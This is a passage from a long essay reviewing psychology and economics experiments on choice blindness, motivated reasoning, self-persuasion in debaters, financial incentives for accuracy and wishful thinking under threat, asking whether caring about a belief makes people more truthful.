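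Grassi and colleagues review other studies suggesting that people do notice more changes when they care about the choice itself. Children who chose between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85 per cent of swaps. Adults caught nearly all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. People were also more likely to notice changes to opinions they held strongly.

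These results give some support to the modest thesis that caring makes people more truthful, but differences in memory could also explain them. A familiar chocolate bar is easier to recognise than a stranger's face, and people remember whether they have cheated in an exam without having to remember which box they ticked. To separate caring from memory, an experimenter would have to raise the stakes at random while keeping the materials the same. The gift of jam and the voucher draw both did this, and neither increased detection.

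### Trusting the experimenter

Whether people report a swap also depends on whom they think is likely to have made a mistake. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, ran a computer version of the faces experiment with 77 students. For two groups, the computer appeared to crash between the first and second swaps. An actor playing a researcher came to fix it, and either seemed sure of himself or admitted that he didn't have the skills. The third group had no crash. The percentages of students who reported each swap were as follows:

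| | Competent researcher | Incompetent researcher | No crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First swap, before the crash | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| Second swap, soon after it | 11% | 44% | 13% |
| Third swap | 15% | 30% | 29% |

The students who met the incompetent researcher were four times as likely to report the next swap as those who met the competent one. By the third swap, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In two more experiments, Marchant and colleagues used a talkative stranger in the waiting room or an unpolished welcome message online to create an impression of incompetence before the task began. People again reported more of the first swaps, but the effect soon faded.

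The students could object without accusing anyone aloud, because one of the buttons for explaining a choice read "I chose the other card". Even after the crash, fewer than half used it. Embarrassment in front of a researcher therefore can't be the whole reason for their silence, although pressing the button still meant claiming that something had gone wrong.

Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint sense of error, which people report only if it is strong enough. If the researcher seems reliable, a participant has more reason to blame her own memory. In the later two experiments, people who expected the researcher to be incompetent also complained slightly more often about pictures they really had chosen. Part of the increase in reported swaps may therefore have come from a greater readiness to report errors rather than from noticing more of them.

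Participants' complaints can also be mistaken. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the face they had wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement. People seem to work out what they chose partly from what they remember doing. This makes it easier to believe participants who say they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

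### Whether keeping quiet is insincere

Confabulation requires good faith, so people who notice a swap and still explain why they chose the picture in front of them are not confabulating. Eight of the ten people who reported nothing to Grassi and colleagues later said they had come up with reasons for the pictures shown. Grassi and colleagues call this confabulation. But if these people knew they had chosen the other picture and said they had chosen this one for its colours, they said something they did not believe.

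How the experiments bear on the parity objection depends on whether participants notice that their choices were swapped. If they don't notice, they are sincere but unreliable. If they notice and go along with the swap, they are more reliable judges of their own minds but less sincere. The second possibility is worse for the idea that caring secures truthfulness, because sincerity is the part of truthfulness that caring was most likely to protect.

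How much worse this is depends on why people did not report the swaps. Grassi and colleagues asked them, and most of the explanations were innocent. Of 13 people who had reported some swaps but not others, 11 said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven thought the experiment had gone wrong. Nine of the ten who reported no swaps thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

A person who wrongly thinks she pressed the wrong key still knows that she preferred the other picture. She may well mean it if she says "the light in this one is lovely", but if she says "I chose it for the light", she is making up a motive for what she believes was a mistake. The fully sincere answer would be "I think I pressed the wrong key", and many participants eventually said something like it. One reported being unsure during earlier swaps but certain at the sixth, and it is sensible rather than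 dishonest to wait for better evidence before accusing a computer of error.

The people who thought the swaps were part of the experiment have a different excuse. One of them said "Huh? I did not choose that" at the first two swaps, but gave reasons for the picture anyway. If she thought the researchers wanted reasons for whatever appeared on the screen, she was acting like a student who argues an assigned side in a debate. The student isn't lying, because everyone knows the side was assigned. The researchers did know about the swap, but they also took her reasons as an answer to their question.

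Others changed their minds. One participant said that the two pictures looked similar but this one looked "more vivid", and later identified the swap correctly. That could be an honest account of what the person now preferred. The philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argue that choice blindness may involve a change of choice rather than ignorance of one's own mind. Grassi and colleagues agree that people change their choices, but think people usually know they are doing so.

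These explanations rule out treating all the silence as lying, but people gave them afterwards, from a list the researchers supplied, when asked why they had behaved as they did. Nisbett and Wilson thought people answer that kind of question with whatever sounds plausible. "I thought I pressed the wrong key" is more flattering than "I didn't want to make a fuss" or "I didn't care", which were also on the list in similar words. The participants did estimate quite accurately how many swaps they had reported, so they were good at describing what they did, but it is harder to check whether they were equally good at explaining why.

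Grassi and colleagues suggest that people will report a swap when they mind having their choice altered more than they mind correcting it and showing distrust. On that account, participants in a laboratory may care more about being cooperative than about which photograph a computer has recorded. The benefit of going along with the researcher is a belief stake. Caring about other people's approval can therefore make a person less sincere even when she knows the truth.

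### Reasons as something to give to other people

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a different explanation of why people produce reasons so readily. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that the main function of reasoning is to persuade other people and to judge their attempts to persuade us. If they are right, a person who answers "Why did you choose this?" is defending her choice more than reporting its cause. She can start with a weak reason because an unconvinced listener will object, and she can then look for a better one.

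The theory predicts that people will be lenient with their own arguments and strict with other people's. Emmanuel Trouche, working with Johansson, Hall and Mercier, tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016) by adapting the choice-blindness method. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then judged answers and arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one of these was their own. More than half of those who didn't recognise their own argument rejected it. They were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer than a right one.

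Neither the problem nor their ability had changed, so these people could have found the flaw in their argument but did not look hard enough while they thought it was theirs. They may have cared less about the truth when the argument was their own, but it is at least as plausible that they cared just as much and left the checking to others.

David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) had earlier found that checking by others can be very effective. They used a puzzle in which four cards show, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to choose only the cards needed to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Few students solved the puzzle alone,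 but most small groups that discussed it did. Moshman and Geil attributed this to reasoning together, rather than to members copying one another or giving in to pressure.

This gives a defender of the caring claim a better reply than the one about trivial choices. People may be untruthful when a psychologist questions them alone and never objects, but more truthful when others argue back. That fits Helm's reply to Haugeland. But it makes reliability depend on other people's objections rather than on the speaker's concerns. Students who worked alone presumably wanted to get the puzzle right too.

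Correction by others also works less well for people's explanations of their own choices. A group can turn over the card marked 7 to show a member that he was wrong, but it has no such test for a shopper who says she chose a pair of stockings because they were softer. Her friends can tell her that all four pairs felt alike, but they can't see what led her to the one on the right. This makes explanations of our own choices easy to give and unusually hard for others to correct.

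### What people gain from an invented reason

In *Stranger than Fiction* (2018), Bortolotti argues that everyday confabulation has benefits as well as drawbacks. A shopper who wrongly thinks she chose stockings for their softness may go on to believe that this brand is softer than others. But Bortolotti argues that the shopper usually lacks the information she would need to give a more accurate explanation, and that giving an ungrounded one, rather than none, helps her see herself as a competent and largely coherent person who acts for reasons.

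If Bortolotti is right, people who confabulate about a trivial choice still have a stake in what they believe about it, because most people care about being someone who knows what they are doing. That concern would make it harder to say "I don't know why I picked that one".

None of these experiments tested that directly. An experimenter could make some participants feel less sure of their competence and then ask them to explain a choice whose cause they couldn't know. Bortolotti's account suggests that they would be less willing to admit ignorance, while an account based only on people's lack of access to their mental processes gives no reason to expect a difference.

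## Experiments in which people want a conclusion to be true

Few people care which pair of stockings is best, but a house buyer who questions only the bad half of the surveyor's report does so because he wants a particular answer. Psychologists and economists study errors like his by giving people a reason to hope for one conclusion and seeing whether their judgment moves towards it. It often does, but several well-known results could also be explained by people reasonably drawing different conclusions from different beliefs or information.

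### Finding reasons for a wanted conclusion

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

In the studies Kunda reviewed, accuracy goals usually helped. People who expected to justify their opinions to others predicted a stranger's answers to a personality test more accurately and with less overconfidence. The expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. But in one study, people who expected to justify their predictions about someone gave more weight to irrelevant details about him, apparently because they were thinking harder. Kunda concluded that wanting to be right helps only people who already know a better way to reason and recognise it as better.

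Her account of directional goals runs as follows, for a student who wants to believe that she will do well at university.

1. She searches her memory for support, and recalls her past successes more readily than her failures.
2. She may build a new theory from what she finds, for example that stubborn people like her do well in difficult subjects.
3. She also has several rules for weighing evidence, and tends to use those that favour the answer she wants.
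4. If the resulting case seems good enough to persuade a neutral observer, she accepts the conclusion. If she can't make such a case, she gives it up.

The student feels objective because she doesn't notice that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted a different conclusion. But she can't believe anything she likes. Kunda writes that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

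Kunda and two colleagues tested this by persuading some people that extraversion leads to success and others that introversion does. Those told that introversion was desirable recalled their own introverted behaviour sooner. Even so, extraverts in every group rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had found a similarly limited change in 1959. People they induced to describe a dull task as very enjoyable later rated it 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with the usual rating of −0.45. They had partly persuaded themselves, but their ratings were much less enthusiastic than their descriptions.

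People often want to be accurate and want a particular conclusion to be true at the same time. In a 1976 experiment by Ellen Berscheid and others, participants watched a recorded discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them, and liked them better than the other two. The extra attention did not account for the extra liking. Kunda suggests that participants wanted to know what their date was like and also wanted that person to be nice.

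### Waiting for a better test result

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described how people judge welcome and unwelcome claims by different standards. They ask whether they *can* believe a claim they like, but whether they *must* believe one they dislike.

Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes experiments, published in 1992, in which Peter Ditto and David Lopez told participants that a drop of saliva on a test strip would reveal whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some participants believed that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who thought an unchanged strip meant illness waited longer before they accepted the result.

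In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, and could stop once they had made up their minds. According to Decision Science News, participants who disliked him stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept turning cards over in the hope of finding something nice to say.

Even an impartial person in the saliva experiment might have waited longer before accepting a bad result, so the longer wait may not show a double standard. Suppose that 5 per cent of people have the deficiency and that the test is right 90 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 people, 50 have the deficiency, and 45 of them get a bad result. So do 95 of the 950 healthy people. A bad result is therefore wrong in 95 cases out of 140, or about two-thirds of the time. A good result is wrong in only 5 cases out of 860. Anyone who knew these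 figures would want to check a bad result and accept a good one, whatever they hoped for.

### The motorcyclist and the driver

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) avoided this problem by giving everyone the same evidence. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the procedure.

The participants worked in pairs. They read 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. One member of each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had the same material. Before they bargained, each wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed how much the judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus.

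The pair then had half an hour to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, and the driver started with $10 to pay from. Every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they didn't settle within the half hour, the driver had to pay the judge's actual award of $30,560, and each side paid $25,000 in legal fees.

Babcock and colleagues told some pairs their roles before they read the testimony, and told others only after they had read it and made their guesses, just before the bargaining began. People who knew their role from the start interpreted the case in their own favour and settled less often. Once the analysis allowed for differences in how participants judged the case, the timing had no further detectable effect on settlement, which suggests that learning their role early made people less likely to settle by biasing their judgment.

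Earlier experiments had shown that pairs with more biased judgments settled less often, but this might have been because stubborn people both overrate their case and bargain hard. Changing when people learned their role solved this problem. Stubborn people were as likely to learn their role early as late, so stubbornness can't explain the difference between the two groups.

The result also fits Kunda's report that accuracy goals helped only people who had them before they saw the evidence. It seems easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise a fair estimate later.

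Failing to settle was expensive, since each side would pay $25,000 in fees. Suppose both expect an award of $30,000. Without a settlement, the motorcyclist expects to keep $5,000 after fees, and the driver expects to pay $55,000 including hers, so both would prefer any settlement between those figures. If he expects $40,000 and she expects $20,000, the range shrinks to between $15,000 and $45,000. At the outset, his guess would have to exceed hers by more than $50,000 to eliminate the range. Later, when they have spent most of the fees, a smaller difference can prevent agreement. A sense of fairness can prevent it much sooner, because a motorcyclist who is sure that $40,000 is fair may refuse $25,000 even if refusing costs him money.

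Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, and their results were largely in line with the original. People with legal training show the bias too. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier research in which lawyers and law students were, on average, overconfident and self-serving when they represented one side.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff also reported a simple remedy in *Debiasing Biased Litigants* (1997). They told some participants that people in disputes don't always think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list those weaknesses. This greatly reduced both the bias and the number of failed negotiations. The instructions gave participants no extra incentive to be accurate, so their judgment improved because they looked for different things in the same evidence. Kunda's account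 would predict this if a one-sided search causes the bias.

Autor notes some limits on what the lawsuit experiments can show. The participants had little experience, the stakes were low, and some people may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

A later study, *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022), used people with more experience and more desire to win. It reports field experiments at international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random, so a debater may have to argue for a policy she has always opposed.

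Debaters' factual beliefs moved towards the side they had been randomly assigned, and they became more confident in its position. They learned their side only shortly before the debate, but had begun to persuade themselves by the time it started. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version of the work, reported that debaters were also more willing to donate to causes that fitted their side.

The researchers' payments rewarded debaters for reporting their beliefs truthfully, which makes it less likely that the debaters were just staying in character. This suggests that they were sincere and that their beliefs had become less reliable.

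The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it remained after two things that might have removed it. The first was an hour of arguing with the other side. Discussion had helped the students with Moshman and Geil's card puzzle, but they were working together to solve it. Debaters also hear strong objections, but they listen for weaknesses in them because they want to win.

The second was a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy. In the novelist's formula, multiplying her accuracy stakes by ten would cut her distortion to a tenth. That prediction is hard to apply to debaters, because the payment was only part of what they stood to gain by being right. But if they had been slanting their answers to favor their side, a much larger reward should have given them a good reason to stop.

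It is less clear that the debaters *wanted* to believe their side. Believing a case may help a debater argue it convincingly, which would give her a reason to want to believe it. But if she spends her preparation time looking for arguments on one side, she will also find more of them, and they could persuade her even if she has no wish to be persuaded. In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, Zhang and Rand (2024) ask whether such changes of belief are really self-deception. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having some people prepare the same arguments knowing that they would never have to persuade anyone.

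### The skin cream and the gun ban

The lawsuit and the debates gave people an interest they had not had an hour or two before. Many psychologists are more concerned with the interests people already have, especially in politics. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) asks why people disagree about risks such as guns when good evidence is easy to find. One possible answer is that they don't understand the evidence. Another is that they use their reasoning to defend what their group believes, which Kahan and colleagues call identity-protective cognition.

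They tested these explanations with a table of results that is easy to misread. The following table uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem.

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the skin cream | 200 | 100 |
| Did not use it | 80 | 20 |

These results suggest that people did better without the cream. Of the 300 people who used it, 200 improved, or about 67 per cent. Of the 100 who did not, 80 improved, or 80 per cent. The cream looks effective at first glance because far more people improved with it than without it, and twice as many of its users improved as got worse. But three times as many people used the cream as did not, so the right comparison is between percentages.

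Other participants saw the same kind of table, relabelled to show crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying handguns. With the numbers above, crime would have fallen in 67 per cent of the cities with a ban and 80 per cent of those without one. A supporter of gun control who glances at the 200 sees what she expected and may stop there, while an opponent doesn't believe it, so he looks again and finds the mistake. For some participants, the researchers swapped the column labels so that the correct answer favoured the ban.

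People who were good with numbers did substantially better than others on the skin cream version. On the gun version, answers were less accurate and split along political lines. Kahan and colleagues found that this split was largest among the people who were best with numbers. If a lack of understanding caused the disagreement, the split should have been smallest among them.

They called this effect motivated numeracy, and it would be a serious problem for the idea that caring improves reasoning. Like Caplan's voter, a citizen loses very little by being wrong about guns, but she may lose a lot by disagreeing with her friends. On this account, being better at reasoning makes her better at protecting the belief her friends share.

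The effect has not replicated well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, had a sample large enough to detect it but did not find that people who were better with numbers were more biased. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration policy. People's politics affected how they read the table, but those who were better with numbers were no more polarised than the rest. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several other failures to find the effect, and adds that Stagnaro and colleagues took account of criticisms of the earlier replications in 2023 and still did not find it.

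Connor and colleagues' study supports the claim that people read numbers less accurately when the correct answer conflicts with their politics. The evidence is much weaker for the more striking claim that skill with numbers strengthens this bias.

### Different beliefs without a motive

Even the weaker effect may not involve wanting a conclusion to be true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), argue that the usual designs can't establish that a political motive caused the result. Supporters and opponents of gun control, for example, differ both in what they want to be true and in what they already believe, and either difference could affect how they judge new evidence. Psychologists raised the same objection in the 1970s to research on self-serving explanations, and Kunda calls it the most damaging criticism of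 that research.

Two people could disagree about a study even if neither wanted a particular conclusion to be true, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a sound study gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time and a poor one gets it half the time. A newspaper reports that a study has found that gun bans increase crime. Its readers know nothing else about the study, and before reading the result they think it equally likely to be sound or poor.

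- Anna is 80 per cent sure that bans reduce crime. She thinks a sound study would have had only a 26 per cent chance of this result, compared with 50 per cent for a poor one. She should now put the chance that the study is sound at 26/76, or about 34 per cent.
- Ben is 80 per cent sure that bans increase crime. He thinks a sound study would have had a 74 per cent chance of this result. He should now put the chance that it is sound at 74/124, or about 60 per cent.

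Both have reasoned correctly from what they believed, but someone who saw only their verdicts on the study might accuse each of believing what suited them.

This can't be the whole explanation of the table experiment, because the researchers asked what the numbers showed, not whether the study was sound. But earlier beliefs can also affect how carefully people check. A shopper who sees £400 for a pint of milk on her receipt will look again without any political motive. People who are good with numbers are more likely to find the right answer when they look again, so even a larger split among them could arise without a wish to protect their group. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* asks how exactly motivation is supposed to produce this effect in Kahan's account.

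Psychologists still use this design. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025) compares a skin cream problem with one about whether Muslim prayer rooms increase support for extremism. Participants' beliefs about Islam may differ as much as their wishes do, so any bias the paper finds is open to the same objection.

Tappin and colleagues' argument means that an experiment in which people bring their own political views can't separate the effect of motive from the effect of earlier beliefs. Motive may still shape political reasoning, because people may have formed those earlier beliefs through wishful thinking.

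### Assigning the interest by lot

Lawyers' predictions in real cases tend to favour their own side, but a lawyer may have taken a case because she already thought it was strong. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding at random which conclusion each person has an interest in. If a coin decides who plays the motorcyclist, the people who get that role will not, on average, have started with more sympathy for motorcyclists than the people who get the other role.

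A convincing test has to vary what people want to be true while keeping their evidence the same. Random assignment alone does not ensure this. Ditto and Lopez could assign the meaning of the test strip at random, but one group still received more surprising news than the other. Kunda's experiments on introversion have a similar weakness, because a successful student who hears that introverts succeed has some evidence that she is an introvert, whether or not she would like to be one.

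| Experiment | What differed between the groups | Could earlier beliefs or different information explain the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Saliva test | What an unchanged strip meant | Yes, because most people have reason to think they are healthy |
| Introversion and success | Which trait they heard was useful | Partly, because successful people could infer that they have it |
| Gun ban | The politics they arrived with | Yes |
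| Lawsuit | When they learned their role | No |
| Debates | Which side they had to argue | No |

The lawsuit and the debates therefore provide the best evidence that having a stake in a conclusion can change what people believe. But they don't show that people believed something because it was pleasant. A participant who knows she will have to defend the driver may look for his best arguments only because she will need them soon. Experiments on wishful thinking under threat of electric shock come closer to isolating the effect of wanting something to be true, because participants have no case to argue.

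It matters less for the caring claim whether the wish or the preparation caused the bias, because neither would have affected the debaters' judgment if they had had no side to argue. The debaters wanted to win, which fits the reply that people care about the wrong things. But they could also earn money by being accurate, and offering ten times as much did not remove the bias.

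## Experiments that make errors costly

The debaters stayed biased when their reward for accuracy rose tenfold, but they had been preparing to win an argument. Economists have also paid people for correct answers in simpler tasks, such as memorising lists and estimating odds. These payments give people more reason to be accurate without giving them a reason to prefer a particular answer, so they come close to a direct test of the modest thesis that caring makes people more truthful.

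### When payment helps

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared people who earned nothing, a little or a lot for good performance. Most often, payment did not change average performance, though it frequently reduced the variation in people's results. Camerer and Hogarth did not choose the studies at random, and they invite readers to treat the review as an informed essay.

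They explain the mixed results by treating effort as labour and knowledge as capital. Money can make someone try harder for the next half hour, but it can't give her a skill she lacks. A man who knows no Finnish and has no dictionary won't translate a Finnish letter any better for £1,000 than for nothing.

More effort can improve performance on memory tasks. In one study, people read a list of 28 checks that accountants look for in a firm, and some people could earn 10 cents for each check they remembered. The paid group worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 checks on average, compared with 9.8 for the unpaid group. When they only had to recognise the checks on a new list, the paid group scored 16.3 and the unpaid group 15.8. People can recall more items by searching their memory for longer, but extra time does little to help them recognise an item they are shown.

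Payment also makes little difference when a task is easy. People who repeated strings of four digits, adding 0 or 1 to each digit, had wider pupils when more money was at stake, which suggests that they were concentrating harder. They were no more accurate, because they already got 88 per cent right for the smaller reward. In a few studies, payment made performance worse. For example, people who were paid took longer to solve puzzles that need a sudden insight, perhaps because they put their extra effort into the wrong approach.

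Camerer and Hogarth also noticed that introducing a small payment changed behaviour more often than increasing an existing one. They saw little reason to expect very large payments to have much more effect.

### A month's income for a right answer

Most of the payments in that review were small, so people might still get things right when it really matters. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where their budget could pay for much larger stakes. The small bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), and the large one was 13,000, slightly more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000.

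Each student answered two questions for no bonus and then two questions of a different kind, one of which the researchers picked at random for payment. Chance decided which sessions offered the large bonus. The questions covered four well-known errors:

- **Ignoring how rare something is.** One woman in a hundred has breast cancer. A scan detects 80 per cent of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. A woman with a positive scan has a 7.8 per cent chance of cancer, but most people guess far higher. Some students saw percentages, and others saw numbers of women with a diagram.
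- **Testing a rule the wrong way.** This was Moshman and Geil's four-card puzzle with new cards. Students also solved a version about a bar, where they had to decide which of four drinkers to check for breaking the law on age.
- **Accepting a tempting answer.** A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5.
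- **Anchoring.** Students generated an arbitrary number from their phone number and year of birth. They then estimated a quantity such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

The large bonus made students work harder. They spent 39 per cent longer on each question than students offered the small bonus, but were not much more accurate. The last column of the table below gives the largest improvement in accuracy within the 95 per cent confidence interval.

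| Task | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus (percentage points) | Largest plausible improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting answers | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Rare conditions, in percentages | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Rare conditions, in numbers of people | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Four cards, abstract | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Four cards, in a bar | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the improvement on tempting answers was statistically significant. Anchoring was just as strong with either bonus. Raising the arbitrary number by ten raised the average estimate by about five. The results surprised specialists. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and economics students for predictions, and the average prediction was that performance would improve by about a quarter with the small bonus and by another quarter with the large one.

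Wrong answers to the tempting questions are easy to catch, unlike wrong answers to the others. If the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 110, and together they cost 120. A student who wants the money enough to check will see that something is wrong. But a student who has chosen the wrong cards can go over her reasoning several times without finding the mistake, because she doesn't realise that the card she left out matters. Caring about the answer gives people a reason to check it, but checking helps only if it can expose the error.

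Higher stakes did not improve calibration either. Students answered only about a third of the card problems correctly, but rated their confidence in their answers at 6.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 7. Those with a month's income at stake were about as confident as the others. Students gave these ratings at the end of the experiment and were not paid for them, so they may not have thought hard about them. Even so, one might have expected people who had just spent extra time on a problem to notice how difficult it was.

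### Rewards large enough to do harm

Very large rewards can even make people worse at a task. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009), in *Large stakes and big mistakes*, found this in most of their tasks, with some important exceptions. In their experiment in rural India, 87 people played six games that required memory, creativity or a steady hand. The researchers randomly assigned each person a maximum prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. Someone who won 400 rupees in every game would have earned about half of what a typical villager spent in a year.

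People playing for 40 rupees did about as well as those playing for 4, but those playing for 400 did worst. In another of the experiments, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had to find numbers that added up to a target and to press two keys alternately as fast as they could. With $300 at stake instead of $30, they pressed the keys faster but did worse at the sums.

The usual explanation is "choking", in which pressure makes people anxious or draws their attention to movements they normally make without thinking. Camerer and Hogarth mention that professional basketball players miss more free throws in playoff games than in the regular season.

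Games of skill are only indirectly relevant to truthfulness, because missing a target is not a false belief. The memory games and sums are more relevant, since a person who misremembers or miscalculates usually ends up believing something false. Enke and colleagues did not find clear evidence that having a month's income at stake made reasoning worse, perhaps because their students had plenty of time. Together, the two experiments suggest that very high stakes for accuracy can hurt performance under pressure and often don't help someone who has time but lacks the right method.

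### Threats and ambiguous patterns

The students in Nairobi had no reason to want one answer rather than another, as people do in wishful thinking. Brunnermeier and Parker's model implies that outcome stakes increase wishful thinking and accuracy stakes reduce it. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) tested both predictions by varying the two kinds of stakes separately.

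In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam wore an electrode on one wrist. They had set the strength of the shock themselves, at a level they rated between 7 and 9 out of 10 for pain. Each round went as follows:

1. The computer told the participant which pattern could bring a shock in this round, for example stripes that leaned to the right. It also told her how much she could win for accuracy.
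2. A patch of stripes appeared for 150 milliseconds, leaning slightly left or right.
3. She reported which way it leaned and how sure she was.
4. She waited for up to eight seconds. If the threatening pattern had appeared, she had a one in three chance of a shock. If the safe pattern had appeared, she was in no danger.

Her answer had no effect on the shock, so she had nothing to gain by misreporting what she thought she saw. The threatening pattern sometimes leaned left and sometimes right, so a general tendency to see stripes leaning one way could not affect the results. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones.

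People identified 72.3 per cent of safe patterns correctly and 68.6 per cent of threatening ones. The difference was about 2 percentage points when the stripes were easy to judge and about 8 when they were hardest. Three larger online experiments replaced the shock with a possible loss of money.

| Experiment | Participants | Threat | Task | Small and large prize for accuracy | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
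|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Electric shock | Judge one patch of stripes | €1 or €20 | 4 |
| 2 | 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | Judge one patch of stripes | £0.10 or £8 | 17 |
| 3 | 426 | Losing £1 | Judge the overall tilt of eight patches | £0.05 or £10 | 4 |
| 4 | 407 | Losing £1 | Say whether more of 100 dots are red or blue | £0.05 or £10 | 8 |

To derive their predictions, Engelmann and colleagues used a model much like the one for the novelist waiting to hear from her publisher. It gives the amount of wishful thinking, *W*, as

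*W* = 2*σqZ*/(*M* + 2*λ*)

Here *Z* is how bad the shock or loss would be, *q* is the chance of it after a threatening pattern, and *σ* is how much the person suffers from dreading it. *M* is the prize for accuracy, and *λ* is how hard it is to fool oneself, which increases as the evidence becomes clearer. Wishful thinking should therefore increase as the threat gets worse and decrease as the prize gets bigger or the evidence clearer.

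Only the prediction about clear evidence held in all the experiments that tested it. In the second experiment, wishful thinking was 16.6 points when the prize was 10 pence and 17.0 points when it was £8. Making the loss fifty times bigger raised average self-rated anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 out of 5 but increased wishful thinking by only 2.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

When the prize was large, people took longer to answer and said they concentrated more. But concentrating harder doesn't help much once the pattern has disappeared from the screen.

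The dots in the fourth experiment stayed visible for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. People who said they never counted were correct 73 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for those who said they always did. Those who always counted showed little wishful thinking. People who sometimes counted became more accurate when the prize was large, and their wishful thinking decreased. The larger prize seems to have worked by getting some people to collect better evidence. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result, because people chose whether to count and only reported it afterwards.

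### Whether people believed what they reported

Participants might have reported the safe pattern without believing they had seen it, perhaps because they superstitiously felt that saying "safe" would keep them safe. Engelmann and colleagues checked this by asking them what had determined their losses. The 81 per cent who correctly named the pattern, not their own answers, showed 8.3 points of wishful thinking. The others showed 9.7 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

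The confidence ratings from the first experiment are better evidence of sincerity. The payment scheme rewarded people most for stating exactly how sure they were, and their stated confidence shifted towards the safe pattern by about as much as their answers did. The threat therefore probably changed what they believed.

The threat reduced accuracy most when the pattern was unclear. If it had made people careless by frightening them, it should have reduced accuracy most when the pattern was clear, because people would then have been surest that they were in danger. In rounds without any possible loss, accuracy was also between the results for safe and threatening patterns, as it should be if people were leaning towards the safe answer.

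Leaning towards the safe answer helped when that answer was true, so the threat made little difference to people's average accuracy, but it made them less reliable when the truth was bad news. In the second experiment, with the large prize, people identified 60.3 per cent of the patterns that threatened a loss, compared with 71.2 per cent when no loss was possible. At £8 for a correct answer, that difference was worth about 87 pence, which participants on the website would earn in about ten minutes.

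### Fear and hope

In a fifth experiment, people showed wishful thinking when they could lose money but not when they could gain it. Half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50 pence every time a bad pattern appeared. The others started with nothing and gained 50 pence every time a good one appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with about £8. Those who faced losses showed about 14 points of wishful thinking, while those who faced gains were about 5 points more accurate when the news was bad.

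Guy Mayraz had reported wishful thinking about gains in an unpublished 2011 paper, *Wishful Thinking*. His participants looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price. Some played farmers, who earned more if the price was high, and others played bakers, who earned more if it was low. The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers, and paying participants more for accuracy did not reduce the difference. According to Engelmann and colleagues, later researchers could not replicate the result and found apparent pessimism instead.

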